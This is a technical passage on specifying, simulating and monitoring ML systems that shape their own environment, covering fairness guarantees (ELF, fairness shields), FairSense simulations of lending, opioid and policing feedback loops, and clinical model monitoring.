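Awareness requirements can also cover the domain assumptions a specification relies on. In *From Awareness Requirements to Adaptive Systems*, Souza and Mylopoulos give the example of a program that schedules meetings on the assumption that everyone keeps their work schedule in its calendar. If people stop doing so, the program can work as designed and still schedule meetings when they are busy. Souza and Mylopoulos therefore propose monitoring the assumption along with the goals.

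On Mill Lane, the assumption about requests for a route became false three months before traffic passed its limit. A team that counted requests as well as cars would have had those three months to respond, instead of noticing the problem only once the street was too busy.

To make an assumption checkable, the team has to name a quantity, a limit, a period and a data source. The data source is often the hardest part. Developers of an opioid risk score might assume that patients who are refused medicine soon find other treatment, but they can't check this in the prescription database, because it doesn't record refusals. They would have to collect new data or admit that they are relying on an assumption they can't check.

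### Stating how much deviation is acceptable

In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues take a different approach to uncertainty. RELAX is a requirements language for systems that adapt while in use, such as smart homes. Its formal meaning comes from fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

The bank could score its requirement 1 for a gap of up to 0.05 and 0 for a gap of 0.10 or more, with the score falling evenly in between. Month four would score 0.8 and month five 0.6. If "always" takes the lowest score on the trace, a common choice in fuzzy logic, the six months together score 0.6. Unlike the plain limit, this score distinguishes a small violation from a large one. But it would still be 0.6 if the gap stayed at 0.07 for fifty months, so the bank would also need a rule about duration.

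Souza and colleagues say that RELAX is meant to support adaptations nobody anticipated, while their own method suits fields where predictability matters, such as business processes. Predictability usually matters for safety requirements too. If a team allows deviation, it should state the largest deviation it will accept and how long it may last.

### Guarantees about outcomes years later

An approval gap describes the bank's decisions, but the bank may care more about what happens to applicants afterwards, such as how much they save two years later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, a training algorithm for requirements about these later outcomes. ELF learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier model made predictions about them, so it doesn't need a formula for how a loan changes a borrower's score, as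 Liu and colleagues did.

The requirement takes the form

g(θ) = τ − (the expected outcome for a group under model θ)

where τ is the lowest acceptable average outcome, so the model meets the requirement if g(θ) is zero or less. ELF keeps the probability of returning a model that violates the requirement below a chosen level, such as 10%. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the records into two parts.
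2. It trains a candidate model on one part.
3. It uses the other part to estimate the outcomes the candidate would produce. Each recorded outcome gets a weight, which is the candidate's probability of making the recorded prediction divided by the old model's probability of making it.
4. It calculates an upper confidence limit for g(θ). If this is below zero, ELF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

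For example, if the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the candidate model would approve them 60% of the time, each outcome after an approval counts three times. Each outcome after a refusal counts half, because refusals fall from 80% to 40%.

ELF only works if the old model had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make. A bank with a strict cut-off has no record of how loans affect people below it, so it can't use ELF to judge whether to lend to them.

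The guarantee also assumes that the world has not changed since the bank collected the data. If the outcome takes two years to measure, the records are at least two years old when training starts, and outcomes for applicants under the new model take another two years to appear. The effects of a loan would therefore have to stay the same for at least four years. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unreasonable for long-term effects.

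ELF also assumes that a prediction affects a given person in the same way no matter which model made it. This assumption fails in many feedback loops. On Mill Lane, for example, the time a driver saves depends on how many other drivers receive the same advice.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF with a model that used data about young people leaving foster care in the United States to predict whether they would have a full-time job. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated the outcome requirement for Black or White youth. The algorithms they compared it with always violated at least one of the two requirements, but those algorithms had different goals, so ELF could easily do better on this measure. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model in 91% of trials.

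Only the young people's personal attributes came from real records. The researchers resampled the data on who had a job, used their own classifier to produce the old model's predictions, and generated the delayed outcomes with a formula. In that formula, a positive prediction raises anyone's outcome by the same amount. The requirement was therefore met if each group received at least as many positive predictions as it had from the old model. Loans are a harder case, because the same approval can help one borrower and harm another.

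### Correcting decisions while the system runs

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, called a fairness shield, that enforces fairness by checking each recommendation as a model makes it and can override it. Earlier methods guarantee fairness on average over many possible sequences of decisions, so a particular sequence can still be biased. A fairness shield guarantees that the gap is within the limit after a fixed number of decisions in every possible sequence, while overriding as few recommendations as it can.

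The shield's developers calculate its rules backwards from the last decision. A final gap within the limit has no penalty, and a gap above it has an infinite penalty. For each earlier decision, they choose the option with the lower expected penalty, including the penalty for an override. The calculation stays manageable because it depends only on the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group, not their order. If the developers misjudge what applicants will be like, the shield may override more often than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds. Versions that check the gap at regular intervals need the extra assumption that neither group is too rare in any interval.

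These shields do nothing until the limit is close and then take over completely. The energy shields of 2026 intervene more gradually and are designed to keep results within a wide range in the short term and a narrower one in the long term. In the main example, two companies have paid the same for advertising, so each should get between 40% and 60% of the ads in the short term and half in the long term. When company A is ahead, the shield switches some ads from A to B, and it does so more often the further ahead A is.

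Suppose the probability of a switch is 4(x − 0.5)², where x is A's share so far. At a share of 60% the shield switches 4% of A's ads, and at 80% it switches 36%. If the software would otherwise give A 65% of the ads, A's share settles at about 61.5%. This is still outside the target, so the designers must choose a steeper function or aim below 50%. Cano and colleagues give a procedure for finding the least intrusive function that meets both targets.

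In tests on three standard datasets about criminal justice, income and credit, the average gap between groups after 500 decisions was 0.026 with energy shields and 0.036 and 0.072 with two of the earlier shields. Energy shields overrode about 25 decisions on average, compared with 24 and 6 for the earlier ones. In one of the tests on credit data, the gap was still 0.095, above the long-term target of 0.075. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers the limit of an endless sequence, but applicants need the gap to be small after a finite number of decisions.

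The guarantees also weaken if the model's decision rates change, for example after retraining. An energy shield can then keep the average within a range but can't make it settle at a chosen value. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner reached the related result that no monitor can give a statistically sound estimate of a system's fairness in the infinite long run if there are no limits on how the system may change, because the future may look nothing like the record so far.

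Shields also measure fairness over all decisions since the start, which can hide a recent problem. If the invented bank had equal numbers of applicants every month, its cumulative gap would rise from 0.02 to 0.045 and never exceed the limit, even though the monthly gap did in months four and five. A shield also controls decisions but not their effects. In the earlier lending example, a shield would have enforced the approval rates that lowered group A's average score.

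### Compared with what, for how long and for whom

The formulas leave the bank with choices that change who is protected, including the choice of baseline. Using a launch baseline means accepting any unfairness that already existed. Weber and colleagues set τ to the average outcome under the previous model, which is a low threshold if that model did harm. Their guarantee also covers only one replacement at a time. If the bank replaces its model five times and each replacement has an independent 10% chance of violating the requirement, the chance of at least one violation is 41%.

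Comparing outcomes with what would have happened without the system would be closer to what people usually mean by harm, but nobody can observe that alternative directly. If a recession lowers everyone's credit scores, the bank will miss a baseline set at launch through no fault of its own. Comparing its applicants with similar people at other lenders would help separate the recession's effects from the system's, as long as those lenders don't use the same software.

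The horizon matters just as much, because the invented bank's average increase is 0.01 after three months and 0.025 after six. Energy shields also need a burn-in period, during which the short-term target doesn't apply, because a rate based on only a few decisions isn't meaningful. After four applicants, for instance, the approval rate can be 50% or 75% but nothing in between. Cano and colleagues call the length of this period both a technical and a value decision, and suggest that a college might wait two years before judging the effect on admissions. With a five-month burn-in, neither of the bank's violations would count, but the short-term target wouldn't protect people who applied in those months.

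Finally, the bank has to decide whose outcomes count. A group average can hide harm to some members, as with the chatbot companion, but a requirement that had to hold for each individual would forbid almost all lending, because any borrower might default.

### When requirements conflict

The earlier lending example shows how sensible requirements can be impossible to meet together. Group A had 100 applicants, including 20 reliable borrowers, and group B had 900, including 540 reliable borrowers. The other applicants had only a 50% chance of repaying, so a loan lowered their scores on average. Suppose the bank approves the most reliable applicants first and adopts three requirements: the approval gap is at most 0.05, group A's average score does not fall, and group B keeps the average gain of 31.5 points it had when the bank considered only profit.

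Group B keeps its full gain only if the bank approves 60% of its applicants. The limit on the gap then requires at least 55% approvals in group A, but A's average score falls once approvals exceed 48%. The bank therefore has to give up one requirement:

| Requirement given up | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average score change in A | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap of at most 0.05 | 20% | 60% | +10.5 | +31.5 |
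| No fall in A's average score | 55% | 60% | −2.6 | +31.5 |
| B keeps its full gain | 48% | 53% | 0 | +27.8 |

In the last row, the bank refuses 63 reliable borrowers in group B. Group A's average of zero also hides 28 borrowers who lose an average of 37.5 points.

ELF would return "No Solution Found" for these requirements. It returns the same answer when it has too little data, so the bank would have to find out whether the cause was the requirements or a lack of data. Weber and colleagues define this answer as fair because the algorithm has not returned a harmful model. But if the bank keeps using its old model on new applicants, any harm from that model continues.

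The bank could not settle which row to choose by collecting more data. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness in debates about safe and ethical AI. They say people also have to deliberate about the politics of a system's development and the context of its use. They want developers to create channels for stakeholders to raise problems.

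Their earlier paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who distinguishes several views of such vagueness. On one view, a correct ranking of the options exists and people only have to find it. On another, the values have fuzzy boundaries, and on a third, the values can't be compared at all. Chang's own idea is that options can be "on a par", meaning that none is better but the choice still matters. People then choose by committing themselves to one of the reasons. If the bank's three options are on a par, an engineer who picks one because the software needs a number has made that commitment for everyone else.

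Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, argues for formalising values anyway. He says that principles such as fairness rarely come with measures, thresholds and means of enforcement, so auditors often can't check them. For a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first, he would break fairness down into parts, such as equal access and similar error rates, and limit how much the rate of missed serious cases can differ between groups. But he leaves the size of that limit to policy, and gives governance bodies the final say on high-impact decisions.

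Basir and Dobbe and colleagues therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The lending conflict supports both sides, because it became visible only once each requirement had a number, but quantifying the requirements did not resolve it. A policy that promised "fair lending for all" would have hidden the conflict, and the bank's software would have settled it without discussion. Formalising also carries a risk, because readers can mistake a chosen threshold for a technical fact. The bank can reduce that risk by recording next to each formula who chose the baseline, the horizon and the limit, which groups they consulted, and which requirement gives way in a conflict.

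## Testing requirements by simulating the system and its environment

A bank that requires its approval gap to stay within five percentage points for five years can test a design before using it by simulating those years. The simulation makes lending decisions, updates the simulated applicants to reflect the effects of those decisions, and repeats the process with the updated applicants. FairSense, a tool by She and colleagues, does this for many designs and many assumptions about the applicants, then calculates which designs and assumptions matter most for long-term fairness.

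### From parameters to a ranking

A FairSense analysis has five steps:

1. The developers list the parameters they can set and the environmental ones they can only observe, and give each one or more possible values. They also supply a dataset that represents the population at launch, a shift function and a fairness measure.
2. The program combines the values into configurations, each with one value for every parameter. The lending study has two types of lender, eight settings for how cautiously the bank lends, four possible score gains after a repayment, four possible losses after a default and three versions of the shift function. That makes 2 × 8 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 768 configurations.
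3. The program simulates each configuration several times, because chance makes every run different, and records a trace of each run.
4. It scores each trace, for example by how far the approval gap rose above its value at launch.
5. It fits a regression, a formula that predicts the score from the parameter values, to find the most influential parameters.

The score could be any number that developers can calculate from a trace, such as how many patients go without treatment. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* says that FairSense's real power is in exploring any property that changes over time, but the published FairSense case studies concentrate on fairness.

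The program stops simulating a configuration when

1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores) / (average score × √m) < 0.05

where m is the number of runs so far. The margin of error of the average is then below 5%, at 95% confidence. If the scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, 16 runs are enough. If the standard deviation is 0.02, it takes 62.

This rule gives a reliable estimate of the average, but not of the worst case. The lending study needed only about nine runs per configuration. If a design breaks its requirement in 5% of possible futures, there is a 63% chance that none of the nine runs will show it. When a requirement must never be broken, the team should therefore run more simulations than the rule calls for and look at the worst traces.

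The regression has the form

y = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ + ε

where y is the unfairness score, the p's are the parameter values, the β's are the coefficients that the regression estimates, and ε is whatever the formula fails to explain. The second sum covers pairs of parameters, because one parameter may matter only when another has a certain value. She and colleagues then calculate how much of the variation in the scores each term accounts for, and treat a term as influential if it accounts for at least 1%. This is a sensitivity analysis, a study of how much a model's output depends on each of its inputs.

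### Three simulated systems

In the lending study, one type of lender only maximises profit, while the other must also approve the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, a rule called equality of opportunity. In the opioid study, doctors prescribe according to a predicted risk, and patients with higher risk scores visit hospitals more often. In the policing study, software picks the 50 places with the highest predicted crime, and the police discover a larger share of the incidents there than elsewhere.

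| | Lending | Opioid scoring | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Traces | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Unfairness score | Gap in approval rates between White and Black applicants | Gap in average risk score between men and women | Differences between districts in predicted hotspots |
| Average change from first to last step | Up 3.2% | 0.253% to 2.859% | 0.739% to 21.522% |
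| Configurations with a large rise | About 17% rose by 10% or more | Over 25% rose by more than 3.2% | About 22% rose by more than 25% |
| Most influential parameter | Type of lender (76.5% of the variation) | Type of ML model (97%) | Discovery rate outside the hotspots (69%) |

In the policing simulation, a test at launch would have found almost no difference between districts, but the average score later grew 29-fold. The rankings could also save developers work. In the lending study, the number of points lost after a default accounted for only 1.4% of the variation, so a bank that trusts the simulation doesn't need to spend months estimating that number.

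The opioid result is harder to interpret. She and her colleagues compared two learning methods, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the gap grew much more with XGBoost. They also tried seven values, from 0.3 to 0.7, for the risk threshold that doctors use. The threshold is not among the five most influential terms, so it accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation. That is odd if refusals drive the loop. Perhaps the threshold barely changes who gets too little medicine, or perhaps the gap grows mostly because of how each learning method treats patients with many visits. Running the simulation with the patients' reactions switched off would help to separate these explanations.

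The policing study varied only environmental parameters and kept the prediction model and the number of hotspots fixed, so it could not show whether a different model or more hotspots would help. The study suggests sending some police outside the predicted hotspots, because districts diverged less when police discovered more incidents there. This seems sensible, but the simulation treated the discovery rate as an environmental parameter and did not test a different patrol plan. The regression also left about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

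### Why the profit-maximising lender looked fairer

In the lending study, the approval gap rose less when the lender only maximised profit than when it followed a fairness rule. Liu and colleagues had shown how this can happen in a single round of lending. A fairness rule can lead a bank to accept riskier applicants, whose defaults lower their group's average score. FairSense simulates repeated rounds, so lower scores after one round may mean that fewer people in that group qualify in the next.

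The regression fits this explanation. Less cautious lending and different penalties for default changed the result under the equal-opportunity lender, but hardly at all under the profit-maximising one.

However, the score measured only how much the approval gap widened, not how wide it was at the start. The equal-opportunity lender was also scored on a goal it did not aim for, since equalizing approval rates among reliable borrowers can leave overall approval rates unequal.

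The result also depends on the bank needing a higher chance of repayment to make a profit than a borrower needs to gain points on average. In the study's harshest setting, a repayment adds 8 points and a default subtracts 40, so a borrower needs an 83% chance of repaying to gain on average. A bank that could profit from anyone with at least an 80% chance would lend to some borrowers whose scores would fall on average.

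### Trade-offs that developers can and can't choose

FairSense also looks for configurations that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other configuration does better on one measure without doing worse on another. In the lending study, one configuration had a small rise in the approval gap and a high profit. But when She and colleagues measured the average rise in the credit-score gap instead, fairness and profit conflicted. A bank that looked only at approvals could therefore conclude that fairness does not reduce its profit.

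The opioid study found no serious conflict between fairness and the accuracy of the predictions. It did not count pain relief as a benefit, so this result is little evidence of whether patients would get the right treatment.

In the policing study, configurations with more evenly spread hotspots led to fewer discovered incidents, and the last small gain in evenness came with a large drop in discoveries. But these configurations differ only in their environmental parameters, so they describe different possible cities rather than patrol plans a police department could choose between. Even in lending, a configuration may look good because it assumes a mild penalty for default. A fairer comparison would rank the designs separately within each plausible environment.

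### Running fewer configurations

The number of configurations grows quickly. Ten parameters with two values each already have 1,024 combinations. FairSense reduces this number with a covering array, a selection of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. For three on/off parameters, four of the eight configurations are enough:

| | Parameter A | Parameter B | Parameter C |
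|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | off | off | off |
| Configuration 2 | off | on | on |
| Configuration 3 | on | off | on |
| Configuration 4 | on | on | off |

Whichever two columns one picks, all four combinations of on and off appear. For ten such parameters, 12 configurations are enough.

She and colleagues compared the rankings from these selections with those from the full sets. In lending, 33 of the 768 configurations put about 89% of the pairs of significant terms in the same order as the full set, and the analysis took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours. In opioid scoring, 28 of the 168 configurations matched the full set on about 81% of pairs. In policing, 35 of the 105 configurations gave the same ranking as the full set and cut the time from about 119 hours to 40. Selections that cover every combination of three parameters matched the full sets more closely but took longer. In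 lending, 135 such configurations matched on about 94% of pairs.

Twelve configurations are too few for the regression, though. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, so the formula has 55 terms, each with a coefficient to determine. A selection that covers pairs can also miss a harm that arises only when three parameters have particular values. If stakeholders have described such a combination, developers should add it by hand.

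### Other simulations, other answers

FairSense reuses lending models from a 2020 study by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. The study used Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for building simple simulations of the long-run effects of ML-based decisions. D'Amour and colleagues showed that analysing a single step can fail to predict long-term behaviour, even with only two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

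Simulations can also show when a good score indicates a problem. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems whose predictions enter their own training data, for example because people buy houses that a price-prediction model recommends. The outcome depends on how much of the data comes from people who follow the predictions and how closely they follow them.

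Suppose everyone uses the model's price predictions, and in each round the actual prices vary around them with half the variance of the model's previous errors. After five rounds, the variance of the errors falls to about 3% of its original value. If the prices instead vary with three times the previous variance, the variance of the errors grows to 243 times its original value over the same five rounds. Veprikov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the errors either shrink to zero or spread out without limit. Their simulations were consistent with this result but covered only simple regression models and two synthetic datasets.

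The errors shrink because people are paying what the model predicts. The model may be no better at predicting what they would have paid without it. A team that scored its simulated traces by accuracy would choose this design as the best.

FairSense's lending result depends partly on how applicants react. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which a group applies more often after receiving loans and less often when it hasn't received them. Wealthier groups also apply more. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, and the men start out richer. The lending programs learn from experience and, in the results below, account for applicants' reactions.

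| What the lender tries to do | Men's gain in wealth for each unit women gain | Lender's profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Also approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Also keep men's and women's average wealth equal | 1.05 | 4.9 |

In the earlier simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the equal-opportunity lender did long-term harm but the profit-maximising one did not. In this simulation, both did almost equally badly. The rule about equal rates covers only people who apply, and men filed about four times as many applications as women, so the lender could satisfy the rule while the wealth gap kept growing.

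This doesn't show that FairSense's answer was wrong, because the two simulations also treat defaults differently. In Eutopia, defaulting leaves a borrower neither better nor worse off. The harm that Liu and colleagues describe therefore can't occur there, and generous lending looks safer than it would if a default damaged a borrower's credit.

The results of simulating one city may not apply to another. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of policing with PredPol and with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where past crimes were densest. In some settings, both methods drifted toward over-policing White neighbourhoods, whereas in the 2016 simulation of Oakland, police kept returning to minority and low-income neighbourhoods.

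The length of the simulation also mattered. In seven of eight settings, police using PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average. But on the last day, hot spots policing based on a year of records did best in six of the eight. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer in the short term but amplified bias faster, so it might do worse in the long run. However, by one of their measures, the average share of police in Black and White neighbourhoods, bias grew fastest in most settings under hot spots policing based on a single month of records.

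These results also depend on assumptions. Semsar and colleagues assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers together have a 75% chance. They also treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred.

### Is a rough model of the environment enough?

She and her colleagues think an approximate model is enough, because developers can try several values for anything they don't know. This works if the true value lies within the range they try and the model includes the links that matter.

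The choice of range affects the ranking. Suppose the traffic on Mill Lane consists of drivers the app sends there and drivers who come without its advice. The team thinks the app sends between 80 and 140 cars an hour and that between 50 and 70 come anyway. If all values in these ranges are equally likely, the app accounts for 90% of the variation in traffic, because its range is three times as wide and variance grows with the square of the width. If the team then counts requests and narrows the app's range to between 100 and 120, the app's share falls to 50%, even though the traffic itself has not changed.

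A high rank can therefore mean that a factor has a strong effect or that the team knows little about it. Both are reasons to investigate, but only a strong effect is a reason to change the design. A factor held at a single value, like the number of hotspots in the policing study, gets a share of zero however important it is.

Choosing which range of values to simulate is riskier when a system has a reinforcing loop, because the loop can suddenly run out of control. In the flash-crash arithmetic, sales grow without limit only above 11.1 further trades per sale, so an analyst who tried only one to five would have concluded that the selling rule was safe.

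Leaving a causal link out of a simulation is a more serious problem than giving a parameter the wrong value. The lending parameters in FairSense include no setting for applicants who give up after a refusal, so no choice of values would have revealed the pattern that Palit and colleagues found. Eutopia would similarly never reveal the damage that defaults do to credit scores. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, adds another link, in which applicants may also drop out after seeing what happens to their peers.

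Changing which links a model includes can reverse the recommendation drawn from it. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes a 2020 study which found that the same fairness constraint can have opposite effects in different situations. The constraint helps only when the "leg-up" it gives people outweighs a "lack of motivation" effect.

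She and colleagues reply that the difficulty of modelling the environment is a reason to use FairSense, because the tool shows which uncertainties deserve attention. They recommend getting the model from stakeholders and domain experts, for instance with causal loop diagrams. Their reply deals well with uncertainty about numbers but only partly with links missing from the model, because the analysis can rank only the uncertainties that someone has already included. Language models playing the applicants might react in ways the developers hadn't thought of, but someone would still have to check that real applicants react like that.

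Simulation is therefore most useful for calculating how a stock changes, the part of foresight that people do worst. A computer can do this easily, but many of the MIT students got it wrong. A pharmacist may know that patients look for another doctor after a refusal, and a simulation can calculate the effects over three years. But if nobody tells the developers that patients do this, the simulation will leave it out.

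### What a check against reality would require

The FairSense study did not compare its simulations with real events. A full test would mean running a real system in every configuration, which She and colleagues consider extremely difficult and ethically questionable, and they know of no existing data that could replace it. They point out that their lending results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, and their policing results with those of Ensign and colleagues. But they took parts of their simulated environments from the same two studies, so the agreement is weak evidence that the simulations match real events. It mainly shows that FairSense can reproduce what earlier models imply.

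Palit and colleagues note that ordinary credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single approval rule, so they don't show how people respond when the rule changes.

Field experiments can also miss feedback. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial of the kind of model PredPol uses. The software chose 20 hotspots on some days, and human analysts chose them on others. The researchers found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two kinds of day, but they did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the software. Comparing alternating days could hardly have shown this, because arrests made on one day enter the records that both the software and the analysts use later.

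A better test would compare places that don't share a loop, such as separate towns, over months or years. For lending, a bank could do the following:

- Before launch, write down what the simulation predicts for each approval rule, including the direction of change and a range.
- Assign the rules to towns at random, using only rules that it would consider acceptable anywhere.
- Follow the people it refuses as well as its borrowers, and record whether they apply again, at this bank or elsewhere.
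- Compare the results with the written predictions, and with a simple forecast that nothing will change.

The test would still be slow, and a handful of towns might differ by chance. The bank could check individual links in the feedback loop sooner. For example, if it approves everyone with a score of 600 or more, applicants with scores of 599 and 601 are nearly alike except for the decision. Comparing how many of each group apply again within a year would show whether a refusal discourages people, without subjecting anyone to a rule that the bank expects to do harm. This comparison covers only people close to the threshold, who may react differently from those far below it.

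A link that passes such a check can still produce larger errors over a longer period. If a model uses a growth rate of 8% a month for requests on Mill Lane when the actual rate is 10%, its forecast is less than 2% too low after one month. After a year, it predicts about 201 requests an hour instead of 251, which is 20% too low.

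## Monitoring, revising and stopping a deployed system

If a simulation predicts 201 requests an hour on Mill Lane after a year and the real number is 251, only a count of the actual requests will show the error. A runtime monitor is a program that keeps such a count, or checks some other stated property, while the system is in use.

### What a runtime monitor needs

For Mill Lane, a monitor could have these four parts:

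- Property: no more than 200 cars an hour use the street.
- Data source: a traffic counter that belongs to the town.
- Threshold: an alarm at 175 cars an hour.
- Authorised response: the town's traffic manager may order the app's operator to limit how many drivers get the detour.

The app's own records would be a poor data source, because they cover only drivers who ask for a route. Drivers stop asking once they know the detour, so the records could show less traffic on a street that is getting busier.

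The alarm threshold depends on how long the response takes. In the original example, traffic reaches 177 cars an hour in the fourth month and passes 200 in the sixth. An alarm at 175 leaves two months to act, while an alarm at 200 leaves none.

Data can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to feedback. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks on two models used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, but the records may miss patients who go to a different hospital. Monitors can also make mistakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a car may use computer vision to check whether the weather is good enough for automated driving, so errors in the vision system become errors in the safety check.

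The fourth part, the authorised response, is difficult when several companies run parts of one system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, an outside service classifies this as a crisis, and the message leads to a formal report. Each company usually sees and controls only its own part. If the chatbot filed too many reports, each company could reasonably think the fault was elsewhere, so the contract should name someone who can stop the reports.

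### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Checking whether a model's predictions come true can be a misleading way to monitor it in a hospital, because doctors use the predictions to prevent what the model predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

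As a hypothetical example of what retraining then does, suppose that 100 patients have similar symptoms and 40 of them would go into shock without extra treatment. The model gives each patient a 40% risk, doctors treat them all, and only 10 go into shock. In an evaluation that ignores the treatment, the model appears to have overestimated the risk fourfold. Developers retrain it on these records, and it gives each of the next 100 such patients a 10% risk. If doctors act only on risks above 20%, they withhold the extra treatment and 40 patients go into shock. This is a balancing loop with a delay, because the next retraining would raise the predicted risk again.

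Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, in three scenarios:

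- Hospitals used a model that predicted deaths, and developers retrained it once. It lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.
- Hospitals used a kidney model first, and developers then trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- Hospitals used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

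In the first two scenarios, the researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so the models still flagged nine in ten of the patients who died. The drop in performance therefore appears as more false alarms. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, a ward with 900 survivors would have 360 false alarms instead of 180.

The second scenario is the most awkward for developers because a team could build its model carefully and still train it on records that another team's model had changed. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no way of updating models seems to work in every case, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. The study used real patient data but simulated the doctors' responses, and it covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data.

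Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data on data from the following six years. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did no better (0.892). The model had not caused the changes in this data, whereas the study by Vaid and colleagues retrained a model on data affected by its own warnings.

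### When a harmful model looks accurate

The opposite error is more dangerous, because people rarely investigate good results. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

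Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months. Under the new rule, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones do. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival rates of the two groups now differ more. A monitor that tracked the AUC would show an improvement even though 20 more patients died within six months.

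The reverse can happen when a hospital treats high-risk patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a new drug halves the number of heart attacks in the high-risk group. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though treatment guided by the model prevented 20 heart attacks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in the AUC means in each combination of old and new policy:

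| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds only if the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers also ran numerical experiments, in which harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects and sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Because the data were simulated, these experiments show that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

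A loss of calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is a better warning sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. That gap should worry the hospital, though survival could also have fallen for another reason, such as a shortage of nurses.

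Retraining removes even this clue, because the new model predicts 20% and is well calibrated again. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients die without it, so the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer tries it on these patients.

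### Testing whether a prediction changes the outcome

To interpret a change in accuracy, developers need to know whether the model caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several methods for finding out, including CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which is meant to distinguish changes the model caused in a data stream from other changes.

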